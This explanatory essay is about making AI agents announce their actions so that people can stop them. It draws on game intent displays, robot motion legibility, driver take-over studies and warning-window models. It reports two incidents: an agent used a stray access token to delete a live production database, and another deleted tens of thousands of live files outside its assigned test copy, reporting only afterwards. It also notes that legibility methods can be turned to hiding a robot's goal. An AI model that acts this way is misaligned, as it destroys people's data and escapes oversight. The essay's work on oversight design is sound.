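| Enemy's next move | What the display shows | What it leaves out |
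|---|---|---|
| Attack | Damage and number of hits, so "3x4" means three hits of four points | Little that the player needs for this turn |
| Weaken the player | A red arrow pointing down | Which weakness |
| Put harmful cards in the player's deck | A card with a purple border and the number of cards | Which cards |
| Some unusual moves | Three question marks | What the move is |

The attack icon also grows from a dagger to a scythe as the damage rises, so a player can spot the greatest danger before reading any numbers. If an enemy will do two things at once, the sequel puts the icons side by side, whereas the original stacked them.

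In Rock Paper Shotgun's *How Slay The Spire saved digital card games from stagnation*, Giovannetti said the intent system gave players "perfect information". That is a slight exaggeration, because the icons leave some information out. Players remember the missing details after a few attempts, and the question marks are meant to surprise them the first time.

The original game lets players give up the display. An item called the Runic Dome gives them one more energy point each turn, a third more than usual, but hides every enemy's intent. Untapped.gg's guide calls this a bad trade for most players, except perhaps veterans who have memorized the enemies' moves. This is only the guide's judgement, but comparing results with and without the item would be a good test of how much the display helps.

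Even when a game gives players complete information, they can overlook part of it and lose. In *Review Slay the Spire*, the reviewer lost to the final boss by two points on the last turn after forgetting about one of the boss's protections and choosing the wrong attack.

### Where the comparison with games breaks down

Players know that an enemy's attack is bad for them, so they only have to decide how to respond, and they gain from every attack they spoil. An AI agent is supposed to be useful, and most of the actions it announces will be fine. Its overseer therefore has to judge whether an action is harmful before deciding what to do about it, and may wrongly veto a good one. Players don't have to make this judgement, so intent displays in games provide no evidence about it.

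Players also expect danger and watch one screen for it. Suppose an engineer sees 200 announcements on each of 250 working days, and one of them describes a seriously harmful action. The engineer will learn from the other 49,999 that reading them is a waste of time. The designers of *Into the Breach* control how much the player must handle, and Ma told PC Gamer that one more enemy can make a battle impossible while one fewer can make it dull. The number of actions an agent announces depends on the task, and nobody adjusts it to keep the overseer alert.

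Losing in these games does little harm and teaches the player something. The PC Gamer writer lost twice before understanding how to survive in *Into the Breach*, then won on the third attempt at normal difficulty. Because chance plays so little part, players can trace a loss back to the move that caused it. A person overseeing an AI agent, by contrast, may not learn about a mistake for weeks, if at all, and may never find out that an action they rejected was harmless.

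Designers can also make sure that players have practised what they need for the hardest fight. Players of Subset Games' previous game, *FTL*, had complained that its last boss introduced new rules they could not prepare for. Davis explained in the interview Harris wrote up that the final mission of *Into the Breach* therefore uses only what players already know. An overseer has no such guarantee, and an agent's most dangerous action may well be one it has never announced before. *Slay the Spire* can leave out the name of a weakness because the player will meet it again. An agent's announcement should include the details that matter, even when the overseer has never seen that kind of action.

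Game designers also have the advantage of choosing every move an enemy can make. If they can't show a weapon clearly, they can remove it. An agent with access to a command line can combine commands in countless ways, or write a program and run it. Someone who reads "Run cleanup script" then learns almost nothing about what the agent will do. A company can still follow Ma's principle to some extent by giving the agent a few narrow tools, such as one that disconnects a volume and one that deletes it, each with a clear announcement. This limits what the agent can do, so it makes most sense for systems where a mistake would cause serious damage.

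The designers of these games make sure that most warnings come with a possible response. Ma and Davis built the maps of *Into the Breach* by hand and avoided placing two buildings in an L-shape. An enemy in the corner between them would be very hard to dislodge, because many attacks would push it into the buildings. Davis told Game Developer that an enemy the player cannot move becomes an "unstoppable force". When players could see that the next attack was certain to end the game, they had no reason to press End Turn and would probably start again. Ma told the games site Cliqist that the designers therefore gave buildings a small chance of surviving an attack. A warning that an overseer cannot act on is worse than frustrating, because it can create the false impression that somebody is in control.

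The order of play is the feature of these games that applies best to software agents. Software agents can often wait, so an agent can announce an action, give the overseer time to change or cancel it, and only then carry it out. Keeping an unwanted storage volume until the morning costs the company a small fee. Waiting does more harm if the agent is repairing a service customers are trying to use, or if a whole night's work depends on the next step.

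The End Turn button triggers every attack on the board at once, including any the player has overlooked. An agent's software can also improve on this by holding the deletion for the engineer while the agent continues with work that does not depend on it.

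## How robots show people what they are about to do

A robot arm usually stays still while its software plans a movement, so people nearby may think it is idle and get no warning before it moves. Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011), in *Expressing Thought*, report that even robotics researchers sometimes make this mistake and have had narrow escapes when an arm suddenly darted out.

### Movements borrowed from animation

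A cartoon character's eyes usually move to an object before its hand does. Dooley, an animator at Pixar, applied this technique to an animated model of PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. Just before acting, the robot looked where it was about to turn, rolled slightly forwards or backwards and raised or lowered its torso. Before opening a door, it looked around the handle and scratched its head.

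In the experiment, 273 people watched short online clips of the robot about to open a door, ask for help plugging itself in, deliver a drink or show a visitor into a room. Some participants saw the preparatory movements, while others saw only the movements the task required. Those who saw the preparation were more confident that they understood what the robot was trying to do, with an average rating of 5.69 out of 7 against 5.20 in the other group, but they were not significantly more likely to be right. Accuracy depended much more on the scene. Participants described the robot's aim correctly in 84 per cent of cases for the door and only 29 per cent for the visitor, perhaps because a door on the screen is a strong clue.

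This would be a problem for someone overseeing a robot, because a person who feels more confident in a wrong interpretation has less reason to check it. The experiment also does not show whether people understood the robot sooner, because they could replay the clips and nobody timed their answers.

*Anticipation in Robot Motion*, by Gielniak and Thomaz, describes software that finds the moment in a gesture that reveals most about its meaning and moves it earlier. If the most revealing part of a wave is the raised open hand, for example, the robot would raise its hand sooner. People recognised the intention earlier in the altered gestures than in the originals, which gave them more time to respond.

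*Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018), a review of 27 articles, concluded that animation techniques help people understand what a robot intends to do. It also called for tests over longer periods. A movement that is charming and informative at first might just seem slow after many repetitions.

### Legibility and predictability

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two qualities that roboticists had often treated as one. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer a movement's goal from its first part, and predictability is how well the movement matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

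Suppose two cups stand close together and a robot reaches straight for the one on the right. The movement is predictable to anyone who knows the goal, but someone who does not may be unable to tell which cup the robot will take until its hand is nearly there. Swinging the hand out to the right first makes the movement more legible, meaning that the goal becomes clear sooner, but it looks odd to a person who expected a straight reach. When there is only one cup, the straight reach is both legible and predictable.

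Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this to handwriting. People try to write clearly for somebody else, but in a diary they use their usual scrawl, and a friend who opened the diary would expect that scrawl.

### How the observer model works

To plan a legible movement, the robot's software needs a model of the person watching. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, which in the simplest case means taking the shortest path.

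The observer has seen the robot's hand travel from its starting point S to its current position Q. For each possible goal G, the model adds the path so far to the best remaining path from Q to G and compares the total with the direct path from S to G. The greater the difference, the less probable the goal:

P(G | path so far) = exp(−[C(S→Q) + V(Q→G) − V(S→G)]) × P(G) / Z

C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far, and V is the lowest cost of any path between two points. P(G) is the probability of the goal before the robot moves, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. As x grows from zero, exp(−x) shrinks from 1 towards zero but never reaches it, so the model never completely rules out an inefficient movement.

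Suppose the hand starts at (0, 0), the cups stand at (−1, 4) and (1, 4), and both are equally likely at first. Each cup is 4.12 units from the start. Halfway along the straight path to the right-hand cup, at (0.5, 2), the hand has travelled 2.06 units and has another 2.06 to go, so it has not gone out of its way at all. The left-hand cup is 2.50 units away. Reaching that cup by this route would take 4.56 units, which is 0.44 more than the direct path. The probability of the right-hand cup is therefore

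1 / (1 + exp(−0.44)) ≈ 0.61.

Now suppose the hand takes a bent path through (1.2, 2). It has travelled 2.33 units when it gets there, with the right-hand cup 2.01 units away and the left-hand cup 2.97. The detour adds 0.22 units to a journey to the right-hand cup and 1.18 to a journey to the left-hand one. The probability of the right-hand cup rises to

exp(−0.22) / (exp(−0.22) + exp(−1.18)) ≈ 0.72,

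although the whole path is only about 5 per cent longer than the straight one.

The legibility score is a weighted average of the probability of the true goal over the whole movement. Early moments count for more because a movement that reveals its goal only at the end gives little warning. In one version, the weight of each moment is the time left until the movement ends. The table applies this to three moments, assuming that the hand rises one unit per second and reaches the cup after four seconds.

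| Time | Weight | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 2 seconds | 2 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 3 seconds | 1 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Weighted average | | 0.59 | 0.67 |

The predictability score is exp(−cost) for the whole path, so the bent path's score is about 80 per cent of the straight path's. In this example, the robot gives up some predictability to gain legibility.

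To find a legible path, the software starts with the most predictable one and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the legibility score. This procedure produced exaggeration, one of the classic principles of animation, although nobody had programmed it in.

The exact probabilities depend on the unit of length. If the unit were half as long, every difference in length would double, and the two halfway figures would rise from 0.61 and 0.72 to 0.71 and 0.87. A shorter unit therefore represents an observer who expects efficiency more strongly. With the original unit, the probability for the right-hand cup is only 0.88 even when the hand is already touching it, so the model's observer is far more hesitant than a real one. Researchers have to test people to find out which unit fits them.

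A robot that works near people has to meet other aims besides legibility. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (Jain, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner designed to minimize path length while keeping the arm smooth, visible and at a distance from the person. These aims can conflict, since keeping the arm visible may mean moving it closer to the person. The researchers tested the planner on a simulated robot.

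### The first experiments with observers

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test whether the model matched what observers thought. Participants watched a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reach for one of two objects that were close together.

In the legibility test, each person watched one slowed-down video and stopped it as soon as they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a correct answer scored more the earlier it came. The legible movements scored 6.75 on average and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing at random times would have scored 2.5. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of movement accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

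In the predictability test, other participants drew the path they expected, then watched a video of a movement and rated how well it matched that path. Overall, they rated the predictable movements 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. The difference the model predicted appeared for the dot and the human but not for HERB, whose legible reach matched people's expectations at least as well as its direct one.

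The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move and got five different answers. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to be more careful than a human. A third thought it would move one joint at a time. A fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth expected it to push against the other object for support. People roughly agree on what an efficient human reach looks like, but they may not agree on what is efficient for an unfamiliar machine.

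### Text, speech, lights and body movement

A robot can also announce its next action in words. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of signal on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. In an online study, 210 people each watched ten clips of about ten seconds and chose the robot's next action from options such as turning left, going straight or letting a pedestrian go first.

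| Signal | Example | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | No cue beyond the robot's normal movement | about 14% |
| Body movement | Leaning to one side before a turn, or crouching to give way | about 44% |
| Lights | A light on the left before a left turn | about 58% |
| Speech | A voice announcing a left turn | about 82% |
| Text | The same words on a display | about 88% |

Body movement roughly tripled the share of correct predictions but slightly lowered people's confidence, from 4.7 to 4.2 out of 7. In the PR2 experiment, preparatory movements made people more confident but not significantly more accurate. Designers therefore cannot use confidence to measure whether people understand a signal.

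Text and speech scored high partly because some messages were almost identical to one of the answers, which left participants little to work out. The study also did not optimise the body movements for legibility, and a pedestrian on a noisy street may miss a voice that is clear in a video. Even so, the gap between words and body movement is large enough to suggest that a robot should use words when people can read or hear them.

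Combining signals was less useful than the researchers expected. Adding a second signal to text, speech or lights did not improve accuracy, although it raised people's confidence to about 6.1 when the two signals matched. When signals contradicted each other, people were no less confident than they were with no signal. An overseer may therefore feel fairly sure of what a robot will do even when one of its signals must be wrong.

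Some robots project their planned path onto the floor. Designers of driverless cars have tried lights, display surfaces and patterns of movement to show pedestrians whether a car will give way, start moving or turn. Cohen and colleagues describe these techniques but did not test them, and watching a video of a walking robot is a poor substitute for facing a car that might not stop. Like the marked squares in *Into the Breach*, a projected path shows people where not to stand without using words, but by itself it does not show when the robot will set off. A written message on a car can make the timing clear, but only to people who are close enough to read it and know the language.

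Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, argue that a robot should show what it is about to do mainly through its movement, and use other cues when the movement remains ambiguous. This makes sense for a machine that people may see from any direction, often without having chosen to deal with it. The argument is weaker for a software agent, whose overseer is usually reading a screen already.

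### Where legible movement fails

Adding just one more cup, at (0, 4) between the other two, makes the method less effective. When the hand is halfway along the straight path to the right-hand cup, that cup's probability is 0.40 instead of 0.61. The bent path raises it only to 0.49.

If the robot is reaching for the middle cup, bending the path makes its goal less clear. Halfway along a straight path, the probability that the middle cup is the goal is 0.36. If the hand swings right through (0.5, 2), this falls to 0.35 and the right-hand cup becomes the most likely goal. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that in such a case the most legible path is also the most predictable one, so no other path would make the robot's goal clearer.

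In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) used real robots to test how crowding affects people's guesses about which object a robot is reaching for. Forty people watched a robot arm approach a table that held either five evenly spaced objects or 20 crowded ones. The arm paused on the way so that participants could guess its target. Their guesses were significantly further from the correct object on the crowded table, with both of the planning methods tested.

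One of these methods, which the researchers developed themselves, treats the target as attracting the hand and the other objects as repelling it. It did no better than the established method on the tidy table but significantly better on the crowded one, so success in a simple test does not show which method will work best in a real kitchen or workshop. Many participants still found its sharp turns confusing and asked for smoother movements.

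Too much exaggeration can also confuse people. If the robot in the two-cup example sends its hand far out to (10, 2), the model assigns the right-hand cup a probability of 0.88, although the path is nearly five times as long as the direct one. A real observer would probably think the robot was broken or doing something else. The model can't account for this because it assigns probabilities only to the goals on its list.

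Dragan and Srinivasa dealt with this by setting a limit on a legible path's cost function, which restricts how much the robot can exaggerate. They tested different limits with 297 people. Legibility scores rose with the limit up to 40, then stopped rising. In a further test, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. They were less confident about the goal when the limit was 320 than when it was 40, and more inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither object.

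Legibility also depends on the observer's position. A swing to the right may be obvious from above but almost invisible to somebody looking at the table from the side. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes an approach that first projects the path and the possible goals onto the observer's view, then calculates legibility there.

Since legible movements usually take longer, a robot can save time by using them only when they help. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws an imaginary ellipse around the route to the goal. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, the robot exaggerates its movement; otherwise, it takes an efficient path. The evaluation used calculated scores instead of human observers, so it shows that the robot can switch between the two styles but not that people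 understand it better.

Designers can also use the same mathematics to hide a robot's goal. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner, tested in simulation, with a setting that ranges from deliberately ambiguous to highly legible. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), extends the legibility method to deception. A clear movement is therefore useful as a warning only if the robot goes where the movement suggests.

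### Guessing correctly and intervening in time

Most of these experiments asked people to guess a robot's goal, but overseers also have to act on what they see. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend measuring how often people intervene as well as how accurately they anticipate a robot's actions.

In some shared-control systems, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while software estimates which object the person wants and helps guide the arm there. If the help is ambiguous, the person cannot tell whether the software has identified the right object. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) first tested more legible assistance, which is meant to make the inferred target clearer, in a simulation with 20 people and two targets in almost the same direction. The simulation paused halfway, and participants had to say which target the software had inferred. They answered correctly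 in 54 per cent of trials with ordinary assistance, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, compared with 96 per cent with moderately legible assistance and 99 per cent with highly legible assistance. Some participants found the highly legible version too assertive and preferred the moderate one.

The researchers then had 15 people use a real arm to reach for one of two boxes eight centimetres apart. Legible assistance reduced the effort people put into steering by 27 per cent but lengthened the average reach from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. People evidently responded to the arm's movement. According to Liu and colleagues, they eased off sooner because they could see that the software had identified their goal.

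An overseer, by contrast, needs to step in when the software is wrong. Liu and colleagues did not directly test cases in which the software was confident but mistaken, and they caution that a clear, forceful movement towards the wrong object could be harder for the user to ignore.

The experiment closest to overseeing a robot gave a less encouraging result. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised an arm that was meant to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards the right hole at any time. The arm moved efficiently for some participants, legibly for others, and in a way that hid its goal for the rest. The researchers also varied the robot's competence, so that without help it would have succeeded in either 25 or 75 per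 cent of attempts.

The researchers expected legible movement to lead to earlier and more accurate corrections, but found no evidence for or against either effect. The robot's competence did affect how accurately people corrected it. Participants missed about 11 per cent of the corrections the less competent robot needed, compared with about 3 per cent for the more competent one. They also corrected the more competent robot in about 10 per cent of the attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2 per cent for the less competent one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected more of a good robot and stepped in at the first sign of trouble, but gave a poor robot the benefit of the doubt.

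Legible movement may have made little difference because people waited so long to step in. When the robot was competent, they stepped in with an average of 16 per cent of the path left if the movement was legible and 14 per cent if it was efficient. With the less competent robot, both figures were about 4 to 5 per cent. The arm was then so close to its destination that its goal was probably obvious with either kind of movement. This explanation is a conjecture, and with only ten people in each of the six groups, the study could also have been too small to detect a real effect.

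The participants could wait because a push still worked near the end of the movement. Someone who waits until the last moment to stop an agent from deleting a database may be too late, so an earlier signal helps only if people respond to it earlier.

Dragan's thesis also includes an experiment in which people worked with a physical robot on a shared task. The results suggest that legible and predictable movements improved performance and made the work more fluent. This is evidence that people can use such movements to coordinate with a robot, which is different from noticing and preventing a mistake.

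### What legibility could mean for software

A software agent's tool calls form a path, much as a robot arm's movements do. According to *SLOT-V*, researchers have already explored legibility in task planning and other areas where actions consist of separate steps. Designers can adapt the observer model to software agents by measuring the length of a path as its number of tool calls.

The shortest way for an agent to delete a storage volume is to list the volumes, disconnect the chosen one and delete it. Moving the volume to another server starts with the same two steps, after which the agent connects it to the new server. If an engineer sees only the tool calls and considers both goals equally likely at first, they are still equally likely after two steps, and the third step may be the deletion.

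The agent could instead list the volumes and then label the chosen one "for deletion". This adds one step if the agent is going to delete the volume and two if it is going to move it, since it would then have to remove the label again. The model now gives deletion a probability of

exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.73

before the agent has disconnected anything. Like the bent path to the cup, the label is a small, harmless detour that makes much more sense for one goal than for the other. The steps and costs are invented, and the experiments with robots do not show whether an engineer would notice the label.

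A plain sentence on the screen would usually be clearer than the order of the tool calls. The results with Spot favour words over body movement, and developers could also train an agent to write announcements that let readers predict its next action. The order of the tool calls may still help someone checking the work itself, because it does not depend on the agent's own description.

Predictability would help an engineer who has already approved a plan. If an agent always makes a backup before it deletes anything, a missing backup stands out. A colleague who takes over halfway through without knowing the plan needs legibility more than predictability. The five different expectations about HERB suggest that engineers may also disagree about the normal way to tidy up storage. Practice could help. In preliminary work, Dragan and Srinivasa found that people predicted a robot's movements better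 once they were familiar with them, but the benefit was limited, especially when the movements were less natural.

Another problem is that an engineer may correctly infer that an agent means to delete an old test copy and still not realise that it has picked the wrong volume, as in the earlier storage example. This doesn't arise with the cups, because once an observer knows which cup the robot is reaching for, there is nothing else to find out.

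## How long the warning has to last

An overseer who understands a telegraph still needs time to act on it. The response window, W, has to be longer than the sum of four shorter times:

W > t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(stop)

How long someone takes to notice a warning, understand it and decide what to do depends on the person and the display, while how long the agent takes to stop depends mostly on the software. In the storage example, the engineer needed 65 seconds to intervene but had only 60. The engineer took 40 seconds just to notice the warning, so a sound would have helped more than a shorter message.

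### How quickly people respond

People take about a quarter of a second to press a button when a single expected signal appears. They take longer if they have to choose between responses. According to Hick's law, the time grows by a roughly constant amount each time the number of equally likely options doubles. An overseer who gets an unexpected message in the middle of other work has a harder task than either of these, closer to that of a driver who has to take back control from an automated car.

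*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time is the time from the car's request, or from the event that makes a take-over necessary, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took 0.87 seconds when they had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign and nearly 20 seconds when they got a 60-second countdown, probably because the countdown gave them no reason to hurry. People with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seats before they take over.

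In comparisons within the same experiments, drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over, and drivers were a second faster the second time they had to do it. In a handful of studies, drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when the request included a sound or vibration than when it was purely visual. These results suggest that an engineer may be slow to respond to a line of text on a screen, which is easy to miss and may concern something the engineer has never had to stop before. But nobody has shown that the same differences apply to people overseeing software.

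A window that suits the average person is too short for many others. Take-over times have a long tail of slow responses, and Zhang and colleagues found that times varied more in conditions where the average was slower. The published averages may be too low, because they leave out drivers who never responded. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers were in no physical danger.

### A fast response can be a bad one

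Take-over time ends when the driver first responds, even if the response is wrong. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* describes an experiment by Lin in which drivers reacted equally fast whether they had three, four or five seconds of warning. But the car's acceleration was significantly higher with three or four seconds than with five, which suggests that the drivers braked or swerved harder. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a simulator study of 30 drivers, similarly found that the gap to the car in front affected how long drivers took to regain control, but not how long they took to react.

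Drivers need time beyond their first response. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, proposes setting the warning window by predicting the take-over time and adding a buffer. Earlier studies recommended windows of five to 15 seconds. The review calculates that these contain an average take-over time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. One study that compared buffers of three to six seconds found that drivers needed at least four to keep collisions below a preset rate.

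An engineer can click "stop" or "allow" as quickly as a driver can brake, but to choose correctly, the engineer may first have to find out which service uses the volume or ask the colleague who created it. That could take minutes, so the figures from driving don't show how long an agent's overseer needs. They are still a reason for a company testing its overseers to record whether their decisions were right as well as how fast they made them.

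### Warnings in the cockpit

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS II. It estimates how soon another aircraft will reach its closest point, roughly by dividing the distance between the two aircraft by their closing speed. For example, two aircraft ten nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots are forty seconds from meeting.

The aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS warns pilots in two stages. A traffic advisory comes about 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude, so that they can look for the other aircraft and get ready. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory follows about 15 to 35 seconds before that point with an instruction, such as to climb or descend. The system's calculations assume that pilots start the manoeuvre within five seconds. After a 25-second warning, that leaves 20 seconds, enough to climb or descend almost 500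 feet at 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who took 15 seconds to respond would move less than half as far.

Five seconds is enough partly because the pilots are already at the controls, have trained for this alarm and don't have to work out what to do. Warning them much earlier would cause more needless alarms, since either aircraft might still turn or level off.

An agent's software could use the same two stages, showing a quiet notice when the agent starts preparing an irreversible action and sounding an alarm with the full details when the command is ready. This is an inference from aviation, and it would only help if the software could recognise the preparation.

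### Nine seconds and 103 seconds

Two incidents reported in 2026 show how little time an overseer may have when nothing stops or delays the agent. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April, a coding agent doing a routine task in the company's test environment found that some login details did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, found an access token in an unrelated file, and sent a single delete command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

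Crane wrote this account about thirty hours later, when the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had since recovered the database. Railway had kept separate disaster backups, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable. Railway had an interest in reassuring its customers, but it is the better source on what its own systems did and whether the data survived. The nine-second figure comes from Crane. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that Railway carried out the command immediately, without asking for confirmation.

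Most drivers in the take-over studies would have responded within nine seconds. But at PocketOS, nobody received a signal, and there was no pending command to cancel. Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which would have been early enough if the agent had used Railway's dashboard, where customers had 48 hours to undo the same deletion. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by software.

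In September, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. The figures in TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* and other reports come from the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online. The fullest account is InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a later TechRadar Pro article. The developer had asked the agent to make repairs in a test copy and leave the original files alone. While clearing out an old test copy, the agent found 614 folders that were really links to the live files. It followed the links, deleted what it found and told the developer only afterwards.

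At a steady pace, this works out at about 468 live files a second. A person who stopped the agent after ten seconds would have lost about 4,700 files but saved about nine in ten. Even stopping it within the average driver's 2.72 seconds would have meant losing nearly 1,300. At PocketOS, by contrast, the single command did all the damage at once.

The developer might not have stopped the agent even after clearly seeing the first deletions, because they could have looked like part of the clean-up job. The warning had to appear before the command ran and show the right details. According to InternetUA, the agent deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were meant to go. A warning that read "clear the old test copy" would have looked fine however long it stayed on the screen, but one that gave the larger number or listed folders outside the test copy could have revealed the mistake.

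### Working out the best window

A longer window gives slow overseers a chance to respond, but it delays every good action. A simple model can weigh these two effects. In this model, the agent announces an action, waits W seconds and goes ahead unless the overseer says no. The probability that the action is harmful is p, the loss if a harmful action goes ahead is L, and the loss from each second of delay is c. An attentive overseer recognises and stops a share q of harmful actions if there is enough time.

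Response times vary. If they follow an exponential distribution with mean T, the probability of a response within W seconds is 1 − exp(−W/T). A window equal to the mean is then long enough for only 63 per cent of responses, and a window three times as long for 95 per cent. The expected benefit of the window, after subtracting the cost of delay, is

pLq × (1 − exp(−W/T)) − cW.

Waiting one more second is worthwhile as long as it prevents more expected loss than it costs. The two are equal at

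W = T × ln(pLq / cT),

which is the best window.

Suppose one deletion in a hundred is harmful and would cost the company $10,000. Delay costs five cents a second, or $180 an hour. The reviewer takes 30 seconds on average and recognises half of the harmful deletions. The best window is then

30 × ln(50 / 1.5) ≈ 105 seconds.

The table shows the expected result for each deletion the agent announces, using these invented numbers.

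| Window | Loss prevented | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $14.17 | $0.50 | $13.67 |
| 30 seconds | $31.61 | $1.50 | $30.11 |
| 60 seconds | $43.23 | $3.00 | $40.23 |
| 105 seconds | $48.49 | $5.25 | $43.24 |
| 180 seconds | $49.88 | $9.00 | $40.88 |
| 1,000 seconds | $50.00 | $50.00 | $0.00 |

The company does not need to find the exact optimum, because any window between one and three minutes brings at least 93 per cent of the greatest possible benefit. A ten-second window brings less than a third of it.

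Real reviewers may catch far fewer than half of the harmful actions they see. If they catch 13.6% (q = 0.136), the best window falls to about 66 seconds. The window is shorter for a worse reviewer because, in this model, the reviewer misses the other harmful actions however long the agent waits. The result would change if extra time helped reviewers make better decisions, for example by letting them check what is on the volume.

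If pLq is no larger than cT, no warning window is worthwhile, because even the first second of waiting loses at least as much as it saves. In the example where q is one half, this happens when fewer than three deletions in 10,000 are harmful.

Slower reviewers do not always need longer windows. If the reviewer takes ten minutes on average instead of 30 seconds, the best window is about five minutes, and 60 per cent of responses still come too late. Once the average passes 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), the best choice is not to wait at all. The company then needs somebody who can respond sooner, or a rule that holds the action until a person approves it.

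The model's exponential distribution allows almost instant responses, but stopping a real action takes some minimum time. If no one can stop the action in the first ten seconds, the best window is ten seconds longer, provided that having a window is still worth the extra delay. The model also leaves out good actions that reviewers stop by mistake. Suppose reviewers wrongly veto 5 per cent of good deletions, given enough time, and each mistake costs $100. The best window then shrinks from 105 seconds to 102 with the better reviewer, and from 66 to 53 with the worse one.

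### Why a longer window can be worse

The formula treats the reviewer's average response time as fixed, but people respond more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which drivers with a three-second window took 1.14 seconds on average to respond, and drivers with a seven-second window took 3.04. The extra four seconds left drivers only about two more seconds after they had responded. The two averages come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough.

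Someone who sees a countdown of several hours may decide to deal with it later and then forget. Liang and colleagues point out that drivers can also mistake a very early take-over request for a false alarm. In their review, they propose that results follow an inverted U, improving as the window grows beyond the take-over time and then gradually getting worse. They base this on a qualitative reading of earlier studies and call for experiments to measure the curve. Part of the decline they expect comes from inconvenience and inefficiency, so the proposed curve is weaker evidence that long windows make driving less safe.

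The situation can also change during the window. Suppose an engineer sees in the morning that nobody has written to a volume for forty days, and lets a 24-hour countdown to its deletion run. In the afternoon, a colleague starts using the volume to store customer records. The engineer's decision was reasonable, but the deletion would now destroy those records. The software should therefore check the volume again just before deleting it, especially after a long window, and start a new countdown if anything important has changed.

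Delays also add up when each step depends on the one before. An agent that waits 105 seconds before each of 200 actions spends almost six hours waiting. Its users may then switch the delay off, even for the few actions that need it.

### Are agents too fast for people to oversee?

One objection to telegraphing is that software acts in milliseconds, too fast for a person to do more than watch the damage happen. The two deletions seem to support this. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes a related argument that the oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act look ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people.

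But however fast an agent works, ordinary software between it and the volume can hold a delete command for a minute or for two days. Railway's dashboard already did this. Abdelwahab describes the general aim as slowing down destructive actions so that no single click is final.

The delay failed to protect PocketOS because it covered the dashboard but not the older route that the agent used. A delay therefore works only if it covers every route to the action, including old interfaces and any access token the agent might find. It also fails when waiting is harmful. An agent trying to contain a spreading fault may have to disconnect a server within seconds, and a two-minute window would let the fault spread. People have to set limits on such actions in advance.

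Grouping actions reduces the waiting. Railway lets users collect changes to a project, inspect them together and discard individual ones before any take effect. If the agent that needs 200 deletions can announce them as one batch, it waits 105 seconds in total instead of almost six hours. But the reviewer then has about half a second for each deletion, which is hardly enough to read a name. A batch is easier to check when its items are alike and a total would reveal a mistake, as it could have with the 55,550 files. Grouping fails when one dangerous item looks like all the others, or when the agent has to see the result of one step before it can choose the next.

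An automated reviewer can keep up with the agent and hold only the doubtful actions for a person to review. Claude Code's automated check does something similar.

Suppose such a filter holds 5 per cent of the deletions in the example, including 80 per cent of the harmful ones. Of the deletions held, 16 in 100 are then harmful, up from one in 100 without the filter. Under the model, this justifies a longer window of about 188 seconds, but the average delay across all deletions still falls from 105 seconds to about nine.

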